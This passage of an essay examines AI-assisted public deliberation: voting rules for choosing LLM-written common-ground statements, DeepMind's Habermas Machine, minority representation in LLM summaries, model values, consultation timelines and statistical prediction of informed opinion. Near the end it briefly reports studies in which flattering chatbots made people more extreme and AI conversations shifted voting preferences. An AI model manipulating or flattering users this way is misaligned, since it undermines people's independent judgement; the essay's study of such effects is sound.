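The researchers also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement itself, first for the general population and then for a population made up only of conservatives:

| Method (abortion) | General population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT, knowing only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
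| GPT, given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| GPT, given descriptions of 20 people | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The model's statements were nearly as good as the veto rule's for the general population but much worse for conservatives. When the model had no descriptions of the people, its statements for conservatives were worse than a random choice. An organiser who tested the model only on a mixed population would have missed this problem.

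The veto rule's success is less surprising because the test measures what the rule is designed to achieve. The voters were also simulated, so the experiment does not test whether real people would recognise the winning statement as common ground. The standard voting rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Which statements count as possible?

A coalition's power to block a statement depends on what else the model might have written. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. If the minority makes up 5% of the public, it can easily block the insult, because it prefers 99% of the model's output. If the model instead writes the insult 99% of the time, the minority prefers only 1% of the output and would have to make up more than 99% of the public to block the insult.

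Whoever chooses the model and writes the prompt can therefore decide which minorities have a veto, without changing anybody's vote. Voting rules that ignore duplicates, such as the Schulze rule, avoid this problem by treating 99 interchangeable neutral summaries as one option, but under these rules the insult would win if a slight majority preferred it.

Chooi and colleagues discuss several ways to choose the supply of statements. One is to use a base model, which has not been trained to be an assistant, because base models seem to be more politically moderate. That may help, but moderate statements may still be unfair to a population that leans one way. Another is to pick a random member of the public and have the model write from that person's point of view, as in the experiments. A view held by 5% of people would then supply about 5% of the statements, provided the model can imitate those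 people accurately.

They also consider giving more weight to statements that people value more, so that blocking a popular one takes a larger coalition. This is appealing in theory, but the organisers would need to know how much everyone values each statement before they could decide who may block it. Using only statements that participants wrote themselves would reduce reliance on a model. But a group could then gain blocking power by submitting many versions of the statement it likes, so the organisers would have to limit how many each person may submit.

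## Can a language model write the group's statement?

Voting rules can choose a good statement only if somebody has written one. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write it. The model turns the opinions of a small group into a statement of their common ground, then revises the statement when members object. The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reach mutual understanding by communicating with one another, although its users communicate only with the machine.

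### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on groups of up to five people. One question takes a group about 15 minutes:

1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving a position and the reasons for it, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model, the generator, reads all the paragraphs and writes 16 drafts of a group statement.
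3. Another model, the reward model, predicts from each member's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting method called the Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winning drafts.
5. The members rank these four drafts themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
6. Each member writes a critique of the chosen draft.
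7. The generator uses the critiques to write revised drafts, which go through the same selection.
8. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

In the first round the software evaluates 64 drafts, and each member reads only four. This reduces the members' reading, but a draft everyone would have liked can lose the simulated election because of a bad prediction, and then no member sees it.

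*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. The reward model was small and dated, but it predicted people's preferences better than a large general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on rankings from earlier participants. So much of the system's success comes from choosing well among its drafts, and somewhat less from writing them.

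### The Schulze rule

Predicted rankings can run in a circle, just as real ones can. Suppose nine people rank three drafts:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze rule resolves the circle by also counting indirect victories. A beats B and B beats C, so there is a chain from A to C. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, which here is the 6 votes for A over B. For each pair of drafts, the rule compares the strongest chain in one direction with the strongest chain in the other:

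| Pair | Strongest chain from the first | Strongest chain from the second | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B: 6 | B→C→A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A→B→C: 6 | C→A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B→C: 7 | C→A→B: 5 | B |

A is ahead of both rivals, so it wins. In effect, the rule sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities. When there is no circle and one draft beats every other head to head, that draft always wins.

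According to Chooi and colleagues, DeepMind's researchers chose this rule because it is clone-proof, meaning that exact copies of a draft can't change the result. This is useful when a language model writes the drafts, because it may write much the same thing many times. If people voted only for their favourite, three wordings of a popular idea would split its supporters, and a less popular idea might win.

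An earlier version of the machine combined predicted scores instead of rankings. Its designers could weight everyone equally or consider only the least satisfied member. But combining scores requires one person's 6 to mean the same as another's, and it lets people gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid both problems but discard how strongly people hold their preferences. Goel and colleagues found that this information helped small groups make better choices.

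### Results with British participants

The 2024 study involved 5,734 people in the UK. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that a little over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The lead is modest, since the figure would have been about 50% if the two kinds of statement had been equally good. The difference in speed was much larger, since the machine took seconds and the people acting as mediators took several minutes.

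Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in. The groups also ended less divided on the issue than they began. In surveys afterwards, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which is some evidence that the convergence did not come from pressure to conform. The change may not last, given how far opinions slipped back after America in One Room. Surveying the same people months later would test whether it does.

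To measure how much weight minorities received, the researchers converted every opinion and every winning statement into a text embedding, then calculated which mixture of the members' opinions came closest to the statement. If three members of a group support a proposal and two oppose it, a proportionate statement would draw about 40% of its content from the two opponents. The first statements were roughly proportionate, and the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. This may be because the people a draft suits least have the most to say in their critiques.

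Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because a good compromise may contain an idea that was in nobody's original opinion. It is still decent evidence that the machine did not simply write down what the majority thought.

The researchers then repeated the exercise as a virtual citizens' assembly, with a demographically representative sample of the UK population. The main findings held up, and on some topics separate groups shifted in the same direction. The representative sample matters because the machine had learned from 2,110 people on a crowdsourcing platform, where over-65s were under-represented. Only the assembly's sample was representative, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the study's whole sample that way.

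The same review reports a less encouraging later study, in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study didn't show participants any AI-written statements, so it measured their expectations rather than their experience. The result still matters for recruitment, because if sceptics stay away, the statement will reflect an unrepresentative group even if the mediator treats every participant fairly.

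### Larger groups and real stakes

Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the experiments tested only groups of up to five people, a size at which human mediators can still compete. With thousands of people, a system that optimizes for approval might settle on a short, bland statement. It would also be hard to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions included opinions the model had made up.

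One proposal is to have the model work in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The model would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage, which is much easier than auditing one enormous summary.

This approach has its own risk of misrepresenting residents. If each stage simply adopted the majority's position, a view held by 20% of residents would have a majority at fewer than one in 100 randomly filled tables, so it would nearly disappear at the first stage. Under the same rule, if the seating were not random, 216 people could decide for all 1,000 by holding six of the ten seats at six of the ten tables in six of the ten clusters. The machine should do better because its statements are supposed to include minority points, but it would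 have to include them at every stage, because a point that drops out early is unlikely to return.

The predictions may also be less accurate for some people than for others, since language models can misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Someone whose ranking the reward model gets wrong in effect loses their vote. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and having the system ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain.

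Participants may also mislead the machine on purpose. A member who wants a mild restriction could demand a ban, hoping to pull the draft further toward restriction. Tessler and colleagues think that people who use the system repeatedly might learn to do this, and they do not know whether participants would act in good faith if a real policy depended on the result.

The designers deliberately left out any check on the quality of participants' information and concentrated on combining opinions fairly. This matters for an informed public will because, unless organisers add a briefing, participants contribute something close to raw opinion. In the critique round, they must respond to a text that includes other people's views, but they don't have to answer an expert, or a neighbour who disagrees.

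Even with a perfect mediator, deliberation would still take people's time. Low and colleagues observe that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and they therefore argue for letting AI agents speak for people who are absent.

### When 51 people outvote 49

The Schulze rule follows majorities, however narrow. In Chooi and colleagues' example of 99 interchangeable neutral drafts and one insulting one, suppose 51 of 100 people slightly prefer the insulting draft. It beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so the Schulze rule selects it. Under the proportional veto core, the other 49 people could block it.

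In a group of five, three people can override the other two. Clone-proofness covers only drafts that every voter ranks next to each other, so near-copies can still change the winner if one or two people rank another draft between them.

Chooi and colleagues accept that minorities did well on average in the experiments, but point out that this does little for a group that was overridden. Their simulations suggest that the Schulze rule usually does a reasonable job, since on abortion its choices were much closer to the veto core than random choices were. In everyday use, a statement worded slightly too much in the majority's favor is probably a greater danger than an insulting one.

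In any case, the fault is in the voting rule, which can be replaced. Chooi and colleagues suggest putting a veto rule inside the Habermas Machine, or restricting the choice to drafts that no coalition can block. Tessler and colleagues likewise say that organisers can adjust the voting rule, for instance to amplify minorities. I expect most of the machine's advantages to remain after such a change, because the generator, predictions and critiques would stay the same, but the experiments used the Schulze rule and so did not test this.

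### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the search for consensus itself, so changing the voting rule would not satisfy them. Volpe (2025), as summarised by Zaghouani, argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. On Volpe's reading, Habermas thought the right kind of discussion requires some prior consensus, but he did not want deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. He cared more that people remain free to argue for themselves. A system that searches for the text people are most likely to endorse could take that freedom away, even if everyone liked the result.

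If a group is split over whether AI agents may make payments without asking, all its members might still endorse a statement that agents should handle money responsibly. That statement would score well without helping to settle the dispute.

Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground, in the linguistic sense, covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't all believe it. A group statement could therefore record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. That would resemble List's meta-agreement, in which people agree on what their disagreement is about. Tessler and colleagues add that the output is only a proposal, which people can criticise or reject.

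This is a good defense of a machine that writes such statements. The machine in the experiments mostly wrote in the style of "we believe", and it learned from what people ranked highly. Groups might rank an honest account of their disagreement above a pleasant generality, but that needs testing.

Zaghouani proposes changing what the system searches for. Each candidate would receive a score of

α · endorsement + β · coverage + γ · diversity − δ · erasure.

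Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinions, and diversity does so only for minority clusters. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on acceptable ranges for the four weights before the deliberation began. Every statement would also include a line naming a conflict the group had not resolved.

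Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times per round. The software would test whether a contribution had influenced a clause by removing the contribution, generating the text again and checking what changed. This is only a blueprint so far, but it addresses a weakness of the Habermas Machine, where participants can criticise a sentence but can't find out where it came from.

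Other critics worry about what people lose when they never meet. CACM's blog post *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that written exchanges through a machine do little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy may fail in practice if the people who agreed to it don't trust one another. But people may be more candid with a mediator that doesn't judge them. That trade-off may be reasonable when a group is choosing the wording of a rule, though probably not in a peace process.

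### Whose opinions get lost in a summary?

Most organisers who use a language model will paste in the comments and ask for a summary rather than run simulated elections. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested 18 models on this task. They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, and had another 4,500 people each write an opinion and rate a summary. They used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how well a summary represents a given person.

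They identified minority opinions in two ways. For each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI has changed people's lives, they asked 1,000 new participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. They also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. The two methods picked out very different people. One participant felt alone in turning to AI for support with trauma, though others had described similar experiences. Another held the highly unusual view that tariffs were good for public discussion of race, but did not feel part of a minority.

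Summaries represented both kinds of minority less well:

| Comparison | Gap in representation (scale 0–1) |
|---|---|
| People who felt in the minority, tariffs | up to 0.08 |
| People who felt in the minority, AI and daily life | about 0.02 |
| Unusual opinions, average over ten questions | 0.036 |
| Randomly chosen opinions, average over ten questions | 0.001 |

A gap of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 18 models, so switching models would not have solved the problem.

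Some of the gap may be unavoidable. A short summary cannot cover a view held by one person in 1,000 as fully as a view held by 600, and it would arguably be misleading if it did. The scores also come from a model that agreed only moderately with human raters, with a correlation of about 0.48. General-purpose language models agreed with them even less, which is a reason for caution about having one AI check another's summary.

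When Zhu and colleagues tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, an opinion's position in the list made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it. Their introduction still lists order bias among the paper's findings, and some accounts say that summaries depend on the order in which the model reads the opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues for this claim.

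Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, and then stopped improving. This gives some support to working in stages, with each summary covering a group of manageable size.

The Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight after the critiques, whereas the ordinary summaries gave them too little. The two studies used different measures and very different group sizes, so the critiques may not be the only cause of the difference. Asking people what a draft has left out is still an easy precaution for any organiser.

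### The model's own values

A model's values may also influence the text. In June 2026, The Economist gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers have used since 1981 to compare moral and political attitudes across countries. The survey's results place each country on a map with two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression.

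Nearly all the models fell on the self-expression side. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that one model from Google and one from Alibaba scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, and that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was the most secular of all. The one exception on self-expression was Talkie, which was trained only on texts published before 1931, but it was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

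These comparisons are with national averages, so many Swedes will hold more extreme views than any of the models. The models also answered in English. But the direction of the results agrees with earlier research. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites two studies, with tens of thousands of participants from dozens of countries, in which GPT models answered moral questionnaires more like people in Western countries than people elsewhere.

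A model's answers to a questionnaire do not show how it will summarise other people's answers. A secular person can write a fair account of a religious group's position, and perhaps a secular model can too. Much may depend on what the model knows about the group, as it did when GPT wrote statements for conservatives in Chooi and colleagues' experiment. The Habermas Machine's generator reads what every member has written, which should help. Its researchers found no sign that bias in its statements affected how participants changed their minds. But they trained and tested it in the UK, where the gap between the model's values and the public's is presumably smaller than in most of the world.

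Voting can correct a slant only if the drafts differ. If all 64 describe a religious objection as a "personal preference", members can choose the least bad version and then object to it in their critiques. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, fears a similar problem on a global scale, where a consultation run through such models could end up with the values of "one narrow cultural corner". She suggests having several models debate the draft, to record their disagreements, and reporting results by region instead of forcing them into a single text. A small group can take a simpler precaution by letting members enter their own drafts in the election.

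## How long does each step take, and which can be shortened?

The Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes per question once its participants are at their keyboards. Finding and briefing them and publishing the result usually take much longer. Organisers can cut a lot of calendar time (from the decision to consult the public until the result is available) without cutting attention (the hours each participant spends learning and talking).

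### From invitation to result

Meta's Community Forums began in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation, which involved 257 people from five countries. A forum on bullying in virtual reality followed that year, with more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Later forums covered chatbots (October 2023), AI agents (October 2024 and November 2025) and AI glasses (November 2025).

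Recruiting people for the forums, which are online deliberative polls, is a large job. Chang and colleagues report that for the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries, of whom 5,476 were interested. The organisers set some of these aside as a control group and invited 3,974, of whom 1,545 took part. That is about one participant for every eleven interviews, even though YouGov already had a panel of people willing to answer surveys.

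The discussion lasted one weekend, but the public report came out more than five months later, in April 2024. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published its analysis of the next forum in April 2025, six months after the event. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), the report on the AI glasses forum, came out in June, about seven months afterwards. Computation takes little of that time. Meta receives the survey results directly and may be able to act sooner, but everyone else waits about half a year to learn what the participants thought.

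Public opinion can change in the meantime. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the 2023 American sample thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% of the 2025 sample.

The table compares the forums with four other processes. Ratifying means that participants, or a wider public, accept the final result.

| Process | Recruiting | Informing | Discussing | Computing | Ratifying or publishing |
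|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Thousands of invitations, then a draw | Spread over several weekends | The same weekends | Members and staff write a report | Members agree on recommendations, months after the start |
| America in One Room | Weeks | Briefing and expert panels | Four days, including the panels | Seconds | No joint verdict |
| Meta forum, 2023 | 16,344 interviews | Briefing and expert panels | One weekend, including the panels | Seconds | Report after more than five months |
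| Remesh policy process | Paid online pool | Part of each session | At most about 40 minutes per person, including informing | Minutes | Vote by 1,000 people, within two weeks of the start |
| Anthropic's interviews | One week, by open invitation | None | 10–15 minutes with an AI interviewer | AI sorts the answers | No vote; report after about three months |

### Two weeks on Remesh

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* contrasts its own two-week process with citizens' assemblies, which can take months to coordinate and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Its researchers ran the process three times with the US public, to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts:

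1. Between 250 and 300 people learn about the issue and take part in a Remesh dialogue.
2. Software picks out answers by bridging, and GPT-4 turns them into draft clauses. The organisers choose which clauses to keep.
3. Experts revise the draft.
4. A second group of 250 to 300 people criticises it, and the organisers revise it again.
5. Another 1,000 people read arguments for and against the policy, then vote on it.

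Between 75% and 81% of the final group supported each policy, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group. Even the vaccine guidelines had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Under one of these guidelines, an assistant should prefer medical journals when they contradict a pharmaceutical company.

Each run cost between $9,500 and $12,000 and had 1,500 to 1,600 participants, who earned $12 to $15 an hour. Even if all the money went on wages, participants spent at most 30 to 40 minutes each on average. The process therefore saved participants' time as well as calendar time, since someone attending a weekend deliberation spends many times longer.

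AI accounts for only part of the time saved. GPT-4 drafted the clauses and software predicted the missing votes, but the organisers also used Prolific, a website with a ready pool of paid research participants, and found experts through their own contacts. They acknowledge that the process suits only issues that people can learn about quickly, and that participants never get to know one another. Letting people take part whenever they like makes sessions easier to organise, but those participants don't see which answers best represent the group.

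### 80,508 interviews in a week

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed far more people in less time. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. It published the results on 18 March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

Interviews took about 10 to 15 minutes in the pilot that Anthropic (2025) ran with 1,250 professionals. The interviewer's opening message in the large study gives the same estimate, according to a transcript that a participant published as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. At that length, the large study's interviews would total 13,400 to 20,100 hours. Conducting them in a week would have taken roughly 335 to 500 human interviewers who worked 40 hours each and spoke 70 languages between them.

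Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The largest group, 18.8%, mainly wanted help to do better work, and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what they hoped to gain from it, they mentioned other priorities, such as time with their families.

Even so, the result is raw opinion, because participants received no briefing and heard nobody else's arguments. They were also all Claude users who had chosen to respond. In every country, at least 60% of them viewed AI positively. A month earlier, the comparable figure was 38.2% in Stanford's sample of Americans, which was recruited to mirror the population. The questions were different, but the gap suggests that an open invitation to a company's customers mostly reaches people who like the product.

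### The steps AI has shortened

AI has mainly saved organisers time by moderating discussions. On Stanford's platform, software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members to talk, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. Organisers therefore don't have to find and train a moderator for every group, which matters at the scale of the virtual-reality forum, where there were enough participants for more than 600 groups of ten. AI hasn't shortened the discussion itself, which can still take a weekend.

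Chatbots can help with the briefing. Before the forum on AI glasses, 56.5% of participants used one that answered questions only from the vetted materials. No committee can check thousands of private conversations, but the committee had approved the materials this chatbot used, though the chatbot could still explain them badly.

The time saved is greatest when people write long answers. At two minutes each, 50,000 responses would take one reader almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a government using AI to process that many in 48 hours to meet a deadline. He warns that the report might look tidy, but nobody would have done the slow, repeated reading that helps people understand one another's reasons.

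AI has done less to shorten recruiting and ratifying. Software can draw a balanced panel in about an hour, but people still have to accept the invitation and make time to attend. Voters also have to read the final text. Prolific and YouGov save time mainly because they already have lists of willing people, which pollsters used long before language models.

### Which decisions leave enough time?

A chatbot answers in seconds, and every process in the table is too slow for that. Decisions about new models allow more time, and recent American proposals specify how much.

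In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary framework for advanced models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order does not require a license. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that officials had 60 days to design the framework.

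A mini-public could not simply use the same 30 days, because the order gives access to the government and a classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models qualify. Organisers would need permission to tell participants what the model can do, since participants would have little to deliberate about without that information.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a longer wait in November 2026. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. The plan applies to research inside the company, so customers could use the model in the meantime. Anthropic already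 follows a 14-day version of the rule, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Decision | Time available | What could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer or action by an AI system | Seconds | Only views collected beforehand |
| Using a new model for research at Anthropic | 14 days | A Remesh process, with no time left to act on it |
| Releasing a model under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | A Remesh process, with about two weeks left to respond |
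| Using a new model for research under Amodei's plan | 60–90 days | A deliberative poll, if organisers prepare early and report quickly |
| A law or technical standard | Months or years | A deliberative poll or citizens' assembly |

A deliberative poll would fit into 60 days only if the organisers recruited participants and wrote most of the briefing before the model was ready, then published the main results within days. Meta's forums took five to seven months to publish theirs. Organisers could save time by using a standing panel that already knows the basics and needs only a short briefing on each new model. But its members would gradually come to know more about AI than the public they represent, so organisers would have to replace some of them regularly.

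The number of decisions is also a problem. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Two-week consultations on each model, held one after another, would have taken eight weeks.

Legislation moves slowly, which gives the public more time to deliberate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's complaint that passing laws "can take time" while AI advances quickly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a rival bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright. If Congress considers whether to slow AI development or ban superintelligent AI, members could wait for a full deliberative poll.

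A consultation that finishes before the law passes may still come too late to affect the product. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, points out in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that companies are already deploying agents and so settling many of the questions by default.

### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose organisers could recruit people instantly and compute the result for free. They would still need people's attention. The number of people required for a given margin of error is

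n = z² · p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the share who hold a view, e is the margin, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. The sample has to be largest when opinion is evenly split, so p is 0.5. A margin of 3 percentage points then requires

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067 people.

Each new question needs answers from about 1,067 people, whether it covers a city or a country. If each person spends an hour on a question, 1,000 questions a day take 1,067,000 person-hours, or about 133,000 people working eight-hour days. Over a year this comes to 389 million hours, more than one hour for every person in the United States.

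A thousand questions a day is also very few compared with the number of people who use AI. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, as Landemore notes. A thousand questions a day would allow about one question a month for every 33,000 of them.

The real requirement is probably higher, because people who deliberate together influence one another, and ten members of one group therefore provide less information than ten strangers. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by

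1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of the group and ρ measures how alike its members' answers are. With groups of ten and a modest ρ of 0.05, the 1,067 people become 1,547. Replacing the hour with a 16-hour weekend would multiply the time by another 16.

If organisers accepted a margin of error of 10 points, they would need only 96 people, and the daily total would fall to 96,000 hours. But a minority that makes up a fifth of the public would then have about 19 members in the sample, too few for organisers to learn much about that group's views. Asking fewer questions would save far more time. If 20 general rules could cover a year's cases, deciding those rules once would take about 21,000 hours instead of 389 million.

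### Can deliberation itself be compressed?

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that deliberation is inherently slow because people need time to understand other perspectives and revise their beliefs. Shortening the process, they argue, would lose the change in preferences that makes deliberation valuable. On this view, AI should make information easier to find and leave the thinking to people.

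They cite Fishkin and colleagues' study of America in One Room for this claim. That experiment compared a four-day event with no event, so it shows that a long deliberation can change minds, but not that an afternoon would have failed to.

Their own review includes evidence that short exercises can have an effect. In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez, a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for their position and gave them no new information. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they got better at seeing other perspectives; the quality of their arguments did not explain the change. Another study cited in the review found that showing people accurately what others believe increased agreement between parties.

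AI may also help people prepare for a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three ways of preparing and measured the distance between the most extreme opinions in each group. After discussion, this distance shrank by 0.56 in groups that prepared with the AI, and by 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two conditions. The overall change in opinion did not differ between conditions. The AI may therefore have helped groups converge without pushing them towards a particular answer, although convergence is not always an improvement.

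The Habermas Machine also left groups less divided after a short exchange. The evidence from Remesh is weaker. Support for a policy rose after participants considered its clauses one at a time, but familiarity could explain the rise as well as careful thought could. Participants also became more likely to say that the public had useful insights for AI, but this is weak evidence that they had reconsidered their views on vaccines or medical advice.

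Meta's online forums provide better evidence that people changed their minds. In the forum on AI glasses, opposition to glasses that record without the wearer's involvement rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and support for letting workplaces and schools make their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. But participants had expert panels and several rounds of discussion, so the results are better evidence that deliberation can move online than that it can be brief.

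A change of mind is also an unreliable sign of deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's voting preferences, and others in which flattering chatbots made people more extreme and certain. A ten-minute format could therefore change opinions substantially without informing anyone.

A more revealing test would check whether the short version moves people's opinions in the same direction as the long one. *DeliberationBench* (2026) does something similar for chatbots, using deliberative polls as a benchmark for their influence on users' views. Researchers could randomly assign people to deliberate for an hour, a day or a weekend with the same materials, then compare their opinions and factual knowledge. They could also survey the participants again months later, since the shifts in Dallas faded.

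Surveys at each stage would help identify the steps that matter. When South Korea held a deliberative poll in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, the organisers surveyed participants before they received any information, after the presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses these surveys to test AI agents, but the same design could show how much discussion adds to information alone. The earlier experiments with information alone suggest that discussion adds a lot.

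Deliberation can probably be shortened, at least for narrow questions. But nobody has shown that half an hour of deliberation can replace a weekend of it, and the safest places to save time are still recruitment, preparation and publication.

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that deliberation is valuable partly because it gives people practice at listening, reasoning and handling conflict, and that too much automation would remove the "productive friction" that builds these skills. This objection would remain even if the short version produced identical opinions. They approve of live translation but not of AI that writes a participant's contribution. They also criticise AI moderators that decide who speaks and rigidly enforce time limits. Software in Meta's forums manages the speaking queue.

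They also suggest that decisions are more legitimate when the process strengthens these skills, but this is a hypothesis. The loss of practice would matter a great deal in a permanent assembly meant to strengthen local democracy. It seems to matter less in a 30-day consultation about a new model, where late advice would be useless.

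## Can informed views be predicted instead of collected?

People don't have time to deliberate on every question that AI systems raise. A computer could answer almost immediately if it could predict what people would think after learning about each question and discussing it. Political scientists began making such predictions from ordinary surveys in the 1990s, and some researchers now hope that language models can make them for questions that no survey has covered.

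### Opinion at full knowledge

The political scientists Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus helped to develop the statistical method. It needs a poll that also tests factual knowledge, for example by asking which party controls Congress. A simplified version of the model is

support = a + b·D + c·K + d·(D × K),

where D describes a person's background and K is their knowledge, from 0 to 1. The software estimates a, b, c and d from the poll. It then sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves their backgrounds unchanged, and recalculates support. The last term lets knowledge affect different groups in different ways.

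Suppose a poll asks whether AI agents should be allowed to make payments. D is 1 for people aged 60 or over and 0 for everyone else, and the estimates are

support = 0.60 − 0.10·D − 0.20·K + 0.30·(D × K).

If average knowledge is 0.25 among younger people and 0.5 among older people, the results are:

| Group | Share of the public | Support now | Support at full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 70% | 55% | 40% |
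| 60 and over | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 55% | 46% |

The two groups have the same poll results, but knowledge shifts their views in opposite directions, and the majority disappears. Real studies use many background traits at once and a formula that keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

Such models sometimes predict a different outcome from the real one. *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package* describes a 2020 model by Ahlstrom-Vij of Britain's referendum on EU membership, in which Remain goes from a minority to a majority once voters are informed. A separate study looked at six past Canadian elections and found that informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one.

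Nobody in the data becomes better informed, which is the method's weak point. The model compares people who already know a lot with people of similar background who don't, and treats the difference in their views as the effect of knowledge. But people who follow politics may also differ in personality or values. If well-informed young people distrust AI agents because they are cautious by nature, teaching the others about agents won't make them cautious too. Some evidence suggests this is a real problem. The number of adults in a person's household should have little to do with voting, but in American election surveys from 1992 to 2008, using it in place of political knowledge still significantly improved the model's fit in three elections out of five.

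A deliberative poll avoids this weakness by informing people and then asking them again. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) applied both methods to the same respondents and found that political awareness mattered a great deal under either. This supports the general idea, but the two methods could still produce different estimates of what an informed public would want. The statistical method also leaves out part of a considered judgement, because K measures what people know but not whether they have listened to anyone who disagrees with them.

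Cardiff University's *How to vote well* suggests a more modest use, in which voters ask a model how they would probably have voted if they were informed, and take the answer into account. A wrong prediction does less damage here because the voter still decides.

### Virtual democracy

Bartels and Althaus's method needs a new survey for every new question. Virtual democracy avoids this by learning how each person chooses in general, then simulating a vote whenever a decision arises.

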